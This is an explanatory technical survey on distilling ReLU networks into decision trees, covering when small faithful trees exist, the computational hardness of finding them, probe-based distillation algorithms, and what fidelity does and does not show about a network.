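These methods replace the tree-fitting program instead of differentiating through it. Tree regularization still needs its predictor, as in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024), which applies the penalty to networks that predict whether a power grid will stay stable.

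Training the network and its surrogate together avoids the need for the predictor, and it can penalize disagreement between the two directly instead of penalizing the length of the tree. *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation* (2025) trains a model that predicts software defects alongside a second model that produces a decision tree, whereas ordinary distillation leaves the teacher fixed. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) found that the surrogate matched the black-box model better when the black-box model's training also took the surrogate's fit into account than when each model learned only from its own loss.

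## When does a faithful small tree exist?

No fitting method can produce a faithful small tree if none exists. For some simple networks, a short calculation gives the highest fidelity any tree of a given size can reach. This maximum depends on the shape of the class boundary, the tests the tree may use and where the inputs fall.

### A slanted boundary

The two-unit network separates its classes along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1. Suppose inputs are uniform over the unit square. Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a rectangle and gives one class to everything in it. If the diagonal crosses the rectangle, let p be the width of the crossing along the x1 axis. The diagonal also falls by p across that width, so the rectangle contains a square of side p that the diagonal cuts into two equal triangles. The network gives the triangles different classes, so the leaf is wrong on at least one of them,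 which has area p²/2.

The whole diagonal runs from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1, so the stretches of all the leaves add up to 1. With L leaves, the sum of their squares is smallest when every stretch is 1/L. The total error is therefore at least

L × (1/L)² / 2 = 1/(2L)

The smallest axis-aligned tree with 99% fidelity has 50 leaves. One such tree divides the square into 25 columns of equal width, then splits each column at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Each column contributes an error of 1/2,500, for a total of 1%. For 99.9% fidelity, the tree needs 500 leaves. An oblique tree is exact with one test. The axis-aligned tree's many tests don't make it obvious that together they approximate a single inequality.

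A boundary that is only slightly tilted from an axis is much easier for a small tree to approximate. If the network's rule is x1 + 0.1x2 > 0.55, the single test x1 > 0.5 agrees with it on 97.5% of the unit square.

These figures assume that inputs are spread evenly. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, describe data that no small axis-aligned tree can classify well. They place groups of four points around (1, −1), (2, −2), (3, −3) and so on, with two points of each group just above the line x1 + x2 = 0 and two just below it, in the other class. A test on one feature divides the row of groups in two and splits at most one group, so every leaf receives almost equal numbers of points from each class. They prove that a tree with s leaves classifies at most a fraction 1/2 + 4s/n of n points correctly. With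 4,000 points and 10 leaves, that is 51%, while the oblique test x1 + x2 > 0 classifies every point correctly. Shrinking the row to fit inside the unit square would not change this limit, because the tree's tests depend only on the order of each feature's values.

### Parity

For a slanted boundary under uniform inputs, halving the error doubles the number of leaves. For parity, the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of features.

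The parity of k bits is positive if an odd number of them are 1. If s is the number of ones, a network with k hidden units can compute parity as

score = ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2ReLU(s − k + 1) − 0.5

Each unit after the first reverses the slope, so the score zigzags between −0.5 and 0.5. With two ones, the score is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, and with three, it is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

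Suppose all 2^k inputs are equally likely, and consider a leaf whose path has skipped at least one bit. Flipping that bit changes the class but leaves the input in the same leaf. The inputs in the leaf therefore form pairs with opposite classes, and the leaf is right exactly half the time. Only a leaf whose path tests all k bits can do better, and it holds just one input. If the tree has m such leaves, its fidelity is

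1/2 + m/2^(k+1)

Moshkovitz and colleagues also derive this formula. For k = 10, 90% fidelity requires m ≥ 0.4 × 2,048 = 819.2, so the tree needs at least 820 leaves. The complete tree, which is exact, has only 1,024. For k = 20, 90% fidelity requires about 839,000 leaves.

An oblique tree can split directly on the number of ones, s, with tests such as s > 4.5, so 11 leaves are enough for 10 bits. Parity is an extreme case, but it shows that some networks with few hidden units have no faithful small axis-aligned tree.

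### Many weak cues

A more realistic difficulty arises when a classifier adds up many weak cues, as a spam filter might with hundreds of words. The majority of 100 bits is a simple model of this. The network's score is the number of ones minus 50, which one oblique test can check.

A tree of depth 10 that predicts the majority of 100 bits reads at most 10 of them for any input. If the bits are independent and fair, the unread ones are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one the tree reads next. Its best prediction is the majority among the bits it has read, as in predicting an election with 100 voters by asking 10 of them.

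Let r be the number of bits read and d the total. The number of ones among the r bits and the number among all d bits have a correlation of √(r/d). For large samples, they behave like two correlated Gaussian variables. Sheppard's formula, which the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove, gives the probability that two such variables fall on opposite sides of their means as arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The agreement between the tree and the network is therefore about

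1 − arccos(√(r/d))/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√(r/d))/π

| Bits read, out of 100 | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 25 | 67% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 90 | 90% |

With r = 10 and d = 100, the agreement is 60%. A direct count gives 61% if a 50–50 tie counts as negative, but under that rule a tree with no tests reaches 54% by always answering "negative". A tree with up to 1,024 leaves therefore gains about seven percentage points over a tree with no tests.

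An exact decision tree for the majority of 100 bits would need more than 10^19 leaves. This follows from a bound that O'Donnell and Servedio prove in *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time* for functions where turning a bit on never changes the answer from positive to negative. If a tree with s leaves computes such a function, the function's average sensitivity is at most √(log₂ s). Average sensitivity is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. For the majority of 100 bits, it is about 8, so log₂ s must be at least about 64.

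Stopping early on easy inputs does not avoid this. *Average-Case Quantum Query Complexity* proves that a non-quantum algorithm for majority must read a constant fraction of the input bits, even on average over random inputs and with some errors allowed.

*Every decision tree has an influential variable* gives a related theorem that serves as a quick check for other networks. If a tree of depth d computes a function with roughly balanced classes, then flipping some single bit changes the answer with probability at least on the order of 1/d. So if no feature can change more than 1% of a network's answers, an exact tree needs a depth of around 100. Passing this check does not prove that a small tree exists. For parity, flipping any bit always changes the answer, but the tree is still huge.

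### What makes a small tree possible

The simplest favourable case is a network that ignores most of its inputs. Boix-Adserà discusses juntas, which are functions of many on/off features that depend on only k of them. A table with 2^k rows describes such a function, so a tree with at most 2^k leaves can compute it. With five relevant features, 32 leaves are enough, regardless of how many units the network has or how many features it ignores. If the features are continuous, having few relevant ones does not guarantee a small faithful tree, and the diagonal is a counterexample with only two.

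Boundaries along the axes also help. A tree can pick out a box in d features with 2d tests, one for each side. This may be why very short trees matched the room-occupancy networks described earlier almost perfectly.

The input distribution can matter as much as the shape of the boundary. Suppose the two-unit network never receives an input with x1 + x2 between 0.95 and 1.05. A staircase fits inside this gap, so a tree with ten columns of two leaves each matches the network perfectly. If inputs fill the whole square, a 20-leaf tree can match the network on at most 97.5% of them.

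Moshkovitz and colleagues extend this idea to more features. They call data in the range from −1 to 1 r-separated if any two inputs of different classes differ by at least 2r in some feature. Cutting every feature into intervals narrower than 2r gives a grid in which no cell contains both classes. For r = 0.1, 11 intervals per feature are enough, which makes 121 cells with two features but about 26 billion with ten. The tree for parity grows exponentially with the number of features, even though its inputs are as far apart as on/off features allow. But a tree needs at most one leaf for each cell that contains data, so if the inputs occupy only 300 cells, 300 leaves are enough, whatever the number of features.

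Correlated bits can also make majority easy for a small tree. Suppose each input has a hidden coin flip, and each of its 100 bits independently matches that flip 80% of the time. About 80 bits then match, so the network's majority vote almost always equals the coin flip. A tree can read two bits, stop if they agree, and otherwise read a third. This tree has six leaves and agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, whereas 90% agreement with the same network took 90 tests on every path when the bits were independent.

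Moshkovitz and colleagues prove a general result that explains this example. Suppose the features are −1 or 1 and a linear rule separates the classes with a margin γ. The absolute weights in the rule add up to 1, and the weighted sum is always at least γ away from zero on the correct side. We can make all weights positive by reversing some features. On every input, the features that point to the correct class must then hold at least (1 + γ)/2 of the total weight. If we draw a feature at random in proportion to its weight, it is right with at least this probability on every input. So for any input distribution, some single feature must be right at least this often. With about 80 bits out of 100 correct, γ is about 0.6 and the bound is about 80%, which matches the accuracy of one bit.

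A tree can keep using this advantage, because the margin also holds for the inputs that reach each node. Combining their result with an older analysis of tree learning, Moshkovitz and colleagues obtain a tree with error ε and a size of

(1/ε)^O(1/γ²)

where O(1/γ²) means at most a constant times 1/γ². The size does not depend on the number of features, but it grows extremely fast as the margin shrinks. A margin of 0.6 gives 1/γ² of about 3. If majority votes can be as close as 51 to 49, the margin is 0.02 and 1/γ² is 2,500, which makes the guarantee useless.

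Margins on real data are often that small. Moshkovitz and colleagues removed records from 13 datasets until a linear rule separated the rest. Only four datasets then had margins above 0.1, and those required removing between 10% and 35% of the records. The other nine had margins of 0.02 or less. On one of these nine, a mushroom dataset, ordinary trees with about 11 tests still had a test accuracy that rounds to 100%, so a small tree can exist without the wide margin that would guarantee one. These experiments used the true labels, and the margins could be wider or narrower for a network's answers.

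### Limits that hold for every distribution

Each favourable case involving the data depends on inputs staying where they are. One might hope for a tree depth that works for every input distribution, perhaps growing slowly as the required fidelity rises. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove that such slow growth never occurs when the tests come from a simple family. Both single-feature tests and oblique tests on a fixed number of features count as simple. For any classifier with two classes, exactly one of these cases holds:

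- For some distribution, no tree of any size gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no limit on depth that depends only on the required fidelity holds for all of them.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every fidelity below 100%.

The proof assumes that trees of some depth d can be right at least 60% of the time under every distribution. Then, for any finite set of inputs, a vote among a fixed number r of these trees can classify every input correctly. Replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree. Its depth is at most r × d, and neither r nor d depends on the required fidelity. Bressan and colleagues then extend the argument from finite sets to all distributions.

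If no such d exists, then for each depth there is a distribution on which every tree of that depth stays below 60%. A mixture of these distributions, each with half the weight of the one before, is then a counterexample to any proposed limit on depth.

For single-feature tests, the diagonal belongs to the second case, because the crowded groups of points keep any tree of fixed size close to 50% accuracy. The same holds for every ReLU network whose class boundary has a slanted stretch, since the data could be concentrated around that stretch. So for nearly all trained networks, we must specify the input distribution before we can claim that a small axis-aligned tree exists. A tree that matches the network on a hospital's current patients could fail badly on patients whose data lie close to the boundary.

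With oblique tests, every two-class ReLU network belongs to the third case, because it can be rewritten exactly as a tree that works for all inputs. But the fixed depth may be large, and Bressan and colleagues do not show how large it is for particular networks.

Their example of a disk shows that a gap in the data can make a small tree possible. No finite set of straight cuts reproduces a circle, and data crowded around the circle can require arbitrarily many cuts. But if no inputs fall in a ring just outside the disk, a polygon whose edges lie within that ring separates the classes perfectly. Eight sides are enough when the ring's width is a tenth of the disk's radius.

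### How networks represent trees

In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies the reverse question of how easily a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent an axis-aligned tree. He measures difficulty by Radon total variation, which adds up how sharply a function bends across all directions. It corresponds to the smallest total weight such a network needs to compute the function, even if the network can be infinitely wide.

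For a function f of one variable, the measure is the larger of

∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(∞) + f′(−∞)|

The first quantity is the total change in slope. If a ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a width w, its slope changes from 0 to 1/w and back to 0, so the total change is 2/w. This is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01. A yes-or-no test is the limit as w shrinks to zero, and its total change in slope is infinite.

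Kumar proves that the same holds in any number of dimensions for a tree that outputs 1 inside a bounded box and 0 outside. Smoothing the tests does not always help:

| Version of the tree | Radon total variation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tests | Infinite | Any number of features |
| Ramps | Finite | One feature, with ramps that do not overlap |
| Ramps | Infinite | Several features, with tests in at least two directions |
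| Sigmoids | Infinite | At least two tests, all at right angles to one another |
| Gaussian blur of the whole tree | Finite | Upper bound grows exponentially with the number of features |

Kumar's argument for ramps with several features has a gap. It relies on an earlier theorem about piecewise-linear functions that are zero outside a bounded region. His smoothed tree multiplies ramps, and the product of two ramps is curved where they overlap, so the theorem does not apply directly.

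These results concern the network's score. Matching the tree's classes is much easier, as a network with four hidden units shows:

score = 1 − ReLU(x1 − 0.8) − ReLU(0.2 − x1) − ReLU(x2 − 0.8) − ReLU(0.2 − x2)

The score is 1 in the box where both features lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and lower everywhere else. For example, it is 0.9 at (0.9, 0.5). The network reproduces the box exactly, with small weights, if it predicts the positive class whenever the score is at least 1. Kumar constructs a smoother score that also has finite total variation, recovers a box exactly at a threshold of 1 and stays between 0 and 1. A sharpness setting brings this score closer to the tree's output of 0 or 1, but doing so raises his upper bound on the total variation.

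In Kumar's experiments, networks learned a box in five dimensions from 100,000 points. As the hidden layer grew from 8 to 256 units, the fit improved and a measure of complexity based on the squared weights rose from 24 to 375. Choosing a better threshold after training also improved the fit without changing the network. Part of that gain probably came from the default threshold being 0, when 0.5 is the natural choice for networks that learned to output 0 or 1.

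The infinite values are not an obstacle to distillation, because fidelity compares classes, and a network with a smooth score can have exactly the same classes as a small tree. Low total variation also does not mean that a small tree exists. The score x1 + x2 − 1 does not bend at all, yet an axis-aligned tree needs 50 leaves to match its classes on 99% of the square. By contrast, the four-unit score bends along four lines, and a tree with five leaves matches its classes everywhere.

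Kumar's distinction between scores and classes matters when a tree has to reproduce the network's probabilities. Suppose a network's probability for the positive class rises linearly from 0 to 1 as one feature goes from 0 to 1. A tree with one test, at 0.5, matches every predicted class. But a leaf with a constant value can stay within 0.05 of the probability only over an interval of length at most 0.1, so matching the probabilities that closely takes ten leaves.

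## If a small tree exists, can it be found?

A small faithful tree can exist even when there is no practical way to find it. Greedy algorithms can miss a tree with only four leaves, and in the worst case no efficient algorithm is likely to find the smallest tree. The search becomes easier if the inputs follow a simple distribution, or if the network's hidden units already encode the tree's intermediate steps.

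### Why greedy splitting can fail

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is positive when exactly one of them is 1. This is the parity of two bits, so a tree with four leaves computes it. A network with two hidden units does too:

score = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5

Suppose the input has 100 independent, fair bits and the network ignores all but x1 and x2. Testing x1 at the root leaves half of the inputs on each side positive, so the gain is 0. The gain is also 0 for every other bit, so it gives a greedy program no basis for starting with x1 or x2. If the program breaks ties at random, a tree of depth 10 agrees with the network on only about 59% of inputs on average. Once a path tests x1, the program picks x2 as the next test, but only 17% of inputs reach a test of either bit within their first nine tests.

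More data does not help, because the exact gain is 0. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives the first formal proof that greedy trees predict XOR poorly when there are many irrelevant features. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) describes a function that has a four-leaf tree but on which every impurity-based criterion fails, including those of CART and C4.5.

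A program can avoid the problem by looking two levels ahead, as *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) explains. But this program still fails on the parity of three bits, because any two tests leave the classes evenly mixed. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that for any depth limit, there is data on which trees built with enough lookahead are almost perfect while a greedy tree stays near 50% accuracy.

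Anyone who can query the network can instead choose splits by influence. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the answer. For XOR, x1 and x2 have an influence of 1 and all other bits have an influence of 0. To estimate influence, a program runs the network on an input, flips one bit and runs it again. A fixed dataset rarely contains pairs of inputs that differ in only one bit. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) note in *Top-down induction of decision trees* that greedy splitting by influence builds the four-leaf XOR tree, whereas splitting by each bit's correlation with the answer may need on the order of 2^n leaves for n bits.

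The influence-based program can also miss a small tree. For uniform inputs, Blanc and colleagues prove that some functions have a tree with s leaves, but the program builds one with about s^(log₂ s) leaves, ignoring smaller factors. For s = 32, that is about 34 million. They also prove an upper bound on the number of leaves, which *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) extends to independent bits that need not be fair. The newer bound is still far too loose to predict real sizes. For example, if a balanced tree with eight leaves exists and 10% error is acceptable, the bound is about 8 × 10^12 leaves.

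### Hardness with examples and with queries

Complexity theory sets limits on all programs, greedy or not. These limits depend on how the program can access the function. With random examples, it receives inputs drawn from a distribution and their classes. With queries, it can also choose an input and obtain its class, as TREPAN does with a network. The table covers functions of n on/off features that a tree with s leaves can compute.

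| Access | Input distribution | Required result | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Any | Accurate tree with at most s leaves | NP-hard |
| Random examples | Any | Accurate tree, possibly much larger | Algorithm with running time n^O(log s) |
| Random examples | Any | Any accurate predictor | No polynomial-time algorithm, under a cryptographic assumption |
| Queries and random examples | Any | Accurate tree with at most s leaves | NP-hard |
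| Queries and random examples | Any | Accurate tree with at most C × s leaves, for any fixed C | NP-hard |
| Queries | Uniform | Accurate tree with at most s leaves | Almost polynomial algorithm |

If a problem is NP-hard, an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most researchers consider impossible. The hardness result for random examples dates from the 1980s. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that the problem is also NP-hard with queries, even if the tree may disagree with the function on a small constant share of inputs.

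The proof turns a graph into a function. Each vertex of the graph gets one bit, and the function is positive when exactly two bits are on and an edge joins their vertices. Consider the path that the all-zeros input takes through a tree for this function. If the path tests neither end of some edge, then the input with just those two bits on follows the same path and gets the same answer, even though the function is positive on that input and negative on all zeros. The path must therefore test at least one end of every edge.

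A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. In a graph with edges A–B and B–C, the smallest cover is B alone. A tree that tests B first needs four tests in total, while one that starts with A needs at least five. The full proof pads the function so that the size of the smallest cover determines the size of the smallest tree. It also concentrates the input distribution on critical inputs, so that trees that make a few errors must be large too.

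Queries do not help here, because anyone who knows the graph's edges can answer them without knowing the smallest cover. Koch and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even if the algorithm is given the whole function as a larger decision tree. Such a tree is easy to rewrite as a ReLU network, so having a network's weights does not remove the difficulty in general.

The problem remains hard even if a somewhat larger tree is acceptable. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that finding a tree within any fixed multiple of the smallest size is NP-hard, even if the algorithm can query the function, when the allowed error is small enough. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm is faster than exhaustive search, but with n features and a smallest tree of size s, it may return a tree with n^O(log s) leaves. For n = 100 and s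 = 32, n^(log₂ s) is 10^10.

Even weaker goals are hard to achieve from random examples alone. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a tree even slightly better than chance. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) assumes that learning with errors, a problem on which much of modern cryptography rests, takes nearly exponential time. It then shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function on N bits that has a tree with at most N leaves, even if the algorithm's output need not be a tree. Vardi's result matters less to someone who already has an accurate network, because the network is already an accurate predictor.

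These are worst-case results. Any tree for the function built from a graph has to test every bit before it gives a positive answer, so it has paths as long as the number of features. A tree that a person could follow is much shallower. For a fixed depth, an optimal-tree solver can try every combination of tests in polynomial time, but this quickly becomes impractical as the depth grows. Vidal and Ferry add that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that leading solvers for one broad class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

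### Faster search with uniform inputs

Querying the network makes some searches easy. If the network depends on only a few of its input bits, a program can find them by repeated halving. It takes two inputs with different classes and, in one of them, flips half of the bits on which they differ. It then pairs the result with an original input that has a different class, and repeats. With 100 bits, the program needs about seven queries to isolate one relevant bit. By contrast, a brute-force search for five relevant bits using random examples would have to consider about 75 million sets of five. Once the program knows the five bits, it can query all 32 combinations of their values and write the answers as a tree.

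For trees in general, the best result assumes uniform inputs, where every bit is fair and independent. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, start from the influence-based method but consider several tests at each node instead of only the most influential one. They prove that all tests with influence below τ can be removed from any tree with s leaves while lowering accuracy by at most τ log₂ s. The influences of all the bits add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ bits are worth trying.

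With s = 32 and an allowed loss of 10%, τ is 0.02 and there are at most 250 candidates at each node. This saves nothing with 100 bits, but it rules out most of them with 10,000. The algorithm's running time is about

n² × (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε))

For fixed s and ε, this grows roughly as the square of the number of features. If s grows polynomially with n, the exponent also grows, but only like log log n.

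The algorithm works even if no small tree matches the network perfectly. If the best tree with s leaves disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the algorithm finds one with at most s leaves that disagrees on at most 5% + ε. When the inputs are uniform random bits, this is almost exactly the task of finding the best tree with a limited number of leaves. *Open Problem* (2022) asks for a fully polynomial algorithm, but *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the 2021 running time.

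### Using the network's hidden units

Boix-Adserà uses more than the network's outputs. He calls the general task PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Given a model from a source class, such as neural networks, and samples from D, an algorithm must return a model from a target class, such as small trees. For every source model and every D, the error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

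Finding a matching tree takes very few samples in principle. If the target class can match every source model as closely as desired, a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough to reach error ε with confidence 1 − δ, however large the classes are. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 300 times a constant. The proof gives no efficient way to find the tree, so the bottleneck is computation.

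To make the computation feasible, Boix-Adserà assumes that the network has a linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden units' outputs on input x. The network linearly represents a function g if there are weights w, with length at most τ, such that

w·φ(x) = g(x) for every input x

The functions that matter for a decision tree are its nodes' AND-clauses. A node's clause equals 1 if an input satisfies every condition on the path to that node, and 0 otherwise. The network must represent the clauses of all the nodes, including the leaves.

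### Finding the XOR tree

XOR has a tree of depth 2, and this network with three hidden units has the property that the algorithm needs:

score = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5

We call the hidden outputs h1, h2 and h3, and also include the constant 1 in φ. The clause "x1" is then h1, "x1 and x2" is h3, and "x1 and not x2" is h1 − h3. We again suppose that there are 100 bits, 98 of them irrelevant.

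The first phase of the algorithm searches for clauses. It starts with the empty clause, which is true for every input, and extends it with each bit and each negated bit, giving 200 clauses. A linear probe then tests each clause by fitting a weighted sum of the hidden outputs to it. The clauses for x1, x2 and their negations have an error of zero. For an irrelevant bit, the probe's best output is a constant 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The tolerance at this level is 0.0625, so the algorithm drops all the irrelevant bits.

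It then extends the four surviving clauses with one more bit or negated bit, which gives 788 different clauses. For a tree of depth 2, the search stops here, having collected 989 of the 20,001 possible clauses.

The second phase joins clauses into a tree. For each clause S, the algorithm estimates

v(S) = the average of S(x) × N(x)

where N(x) is 1 if the network's answer is positive and −1 if it is negative. A leaf at S predicts the class given by the sign of v(S) and contributes |v(S)| to the tree's value. The value of the whole tree is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network minus the share on which it disagrees. Dynamic programming works upwards from the longest clauses, choosing at each one whether to stop or to add a test.

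| Clause | v(S) | Value of the best subtree |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| x1 and not x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Not x1 and x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Not x1 and not x2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| x1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Not x1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty clause (the root) | 0 | 1 |

The root's value of 1 means the tree always agrees with the network. A greedy program gets stuck because v(S) is 0 for both x1 and its negation. The dynamic program has already computed the values of the subtrees below them, and these values show that testing x1 is worthwhile.

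### What the theorem requires

Boix-Adserà proves that if the network computes a small tree and linearly represents the tree's clauses, the algorithm finds a tree with error at most ε. The running time is polynomial in the number of bits, the number of hidden units, the size of the tree, 1/ε, τ, the maximum length of φ(x) and 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. The list of clauses stays manageable because hidden outputs of limited size can represent only a limited number of AND-clauses with small weights.

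The factor 2^r is harmless for a balanced tree because it roughly equals the number of leaves. But a chain with 32 leaves has depth 31, and 2^31 is about two billion. For uniform inputs, this factor disappears because few inputs reach deep nodes. Each node at depth 12 receives one input in 4,096, so cutting off a 32-leaf tree at that depth changes the answer for less than 1% of inputs.

The guarantee requires the network to compute the small tree on every possible input, even those with probability zero under D, so a tree that matches the network only on realistic data is not enough. The blackbox algorithm of Blanc and colleagues still works when the best tree does not match the network exactly, but it needs uniform inputs.

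The property also depends on how the network computes its classes. The XOR network with two hidden units gives the same classes as the one with three, but its hidden outputs depend only on the sum x1 + x2. The best linear estimate of x1 is half that sum, which is off by 0.5 whenever the two bits differ. The mean squared error is 0.125, twice the tolerance, so x1 and x2 fail the probe and the algorithm never reaches the right tree. Greedy splitting by influence would find that tree immediately, since it uses only the network's final classes.

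Continuous features cause another problem for ReLU classifiers. Comparing each feature with several thresholds turns it into bits, but those bits are not independent, because a feature above 0.7 must also be above 0.6. The first phase of Boix-Adserà's algorithm uses uniform bits whatever the distribution D is, so many of its inputs would be contradictory and the network could not process them. The algorithm would need a different way to choose inputs, which the existing proof would not cover.

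### Tests on trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees of depth 2 to 5, with 100 input bits and five trees for each depth. For each tree, he trained a five-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past that layer, to reproduce it. He trained each network on 100,000 random examples, or a million for depth 5. At each level, the algorithm kept the k clauses with the lowest probe error instead of using a fixed tolerance.

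| Depth | k | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes | Accuracy of the five recovered trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 10.7% | All 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | All 100% |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | All 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 100 | 71,525 | 0.003% | 87% to 97% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | Four at 100%, one at 97% |

The networks evidently encoded the trees' clauses well enough for linear probes to find them, although nothing in their training required this. Keeping the k best clauses can also retain clauses that the theorem's fixed tolerance would reject. On the two-unit XOR network, for example, it would keep x1 and x2 because their error of 0.125 is lower than the irrelevant bits' error of 0.25.

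The results are less informative about whether probes are the best way to find these trees. The experiment compares the number of probes only with an exhaustive search, not with a greedy or influence-based program that queries the same networks. In most random trees, at least one relevant bit is correlated with the class, so a greedy program might also do well. Random XOR-like trees would be a more informative test because greedy splitting fails on them.

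In a follow-up with weaker results, *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) extend the method to algorithms that repeatedly update a bit at each vertex of a graph, with small trees as the update rules. The distilled model is a graph neural network that applies these trees over several rounds, rather than a single small tree. Their experiments used artificial graphs with six vertices.

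With update trees of depth 3, the original networks were 100% accurate and the distilled models were about 90% to 91% accurate. With depth 2, the original networks were again 100% accurate, but the distilled models reached only 74% to 76%. Testing every possible clause did not help at depth 2, so skipping clauses did not cause the losses. Inaccurate probes or the shortcuts that Le and Weber used to join the clauses could have caused them. At depths 4 and 5, the original networks were only 88% and 79% accurate, and the distilled models fell to between 63% and 69%.

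Both studies trained networks on tasks that small trees were known to solve. A network trained on medical or financial records may compute a function that no small tree matches, or it may match a small tree without representing the tree's clauses linearly. Boix-Adserà leaves tests beyond artificial tasks to future work.

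## What does a tree that agrees with the network tell us?

High fidelity shows only that the tree and the network agree on a sample of inputs. People usually want to conclude more than that, and each further conclusion needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the tree | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It predicts the network's answers on familiar data | Agreement on fresh inputs from the same source, including within subgroups |
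| It predicts the network's answers on other inputs | Agreement on inputs of those kinds, or a proof that covers them |
| It describes how the network computes its answers | Experiments that change the network's inputs or hidden units and compare the effects with what the tree implies |

A tree can agree with the network on all familiar data and still rely on different features and disagree with it on new data. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The model answers "positive" when x2 is at least 0, and its explanation does so when x1 is at least 0. The two agree on every input that occurs, so fidelity is 100% even though the explanation names the wrong feature. If the features became independent, each at least 0 half of the time, fidelity would drop to 50%.

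A tree that agreed with the network on every possible input would show which features matter, but not how the network combines them. One tree with four leaves matches both XOR networks from the previous section, but only one of the networks has a hidden unit that outputs x1, the feature the tree tests first.

Frosst and Hinton write that their soft tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". They use the tree itself to make the predictions, so the path through it is the reason for each answer. The problem arises when the network makes the predictions and someone presents the tree as the reason for them.

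### Where the disagreements fall

Suppose a bank's network approves or rejects loans. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 are employees and 100 are self-employed, and the network approves half of each group. A tree matches the network on all 900 employees but rejects every self-employed applicant, so it agrees with the network on only 50 of those 100. The tree's overall fidelity is 950/1,000, or 95%, but its fidelity for self-employed applicants is 50%, no better than random guessing.

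In general, if overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share w of the inputs, fidelity within the group can be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/w

or zero if this is negative. At 95% overall, a group with a tenth of the inputs could have 50%, and a group with a twentieth could have 0%. The overall figure also changes with the mix of applicants. If half of the applicants were self-employed, the same tree would have a fidelity of 75% to the same network.

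Burger proposes a score that makes such failures easier to see, by comparing the surrogate with a simple reference such as a constant prediction:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate) / (disagreement of the reference)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. In the loan example, a constant answer disagrees with the network on half of each group, so the tree's skill is 0.9 overall, 1 for employees and 0 for the self-employed. Burger's simple models near a network's class boundary were scored on probabilities instead of classes. Their average skill was 0.74 over the full neighbourhoods but 0.26 close to the points they were supposed to explain. Only 4.3% of the test inputs lay that close.

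Real surrogates also have such gaps. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how well sparse trees and another kind of simple model imitated black-box classifiers for different groups of people. Fidelity for a group differed from the average by up to 13.5 percentage points. It differed by 0.1 to 7.4 points between groups defined by attributes such as sex and race.

Some of these gaps are visible in the tree itself. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) gives each leaf its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box predicts the leaf's class. In the loan example, a leaf that held only self-employed applicants would show 50%. But a tree that never tested employment might spread those applicants evenly over ten leaves, and every leaf could then show 95%. Auditors therefore need to measure fidelity directly for each group they care about, using enough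 examples of each. With 100 people in a group, a measured fidelity of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

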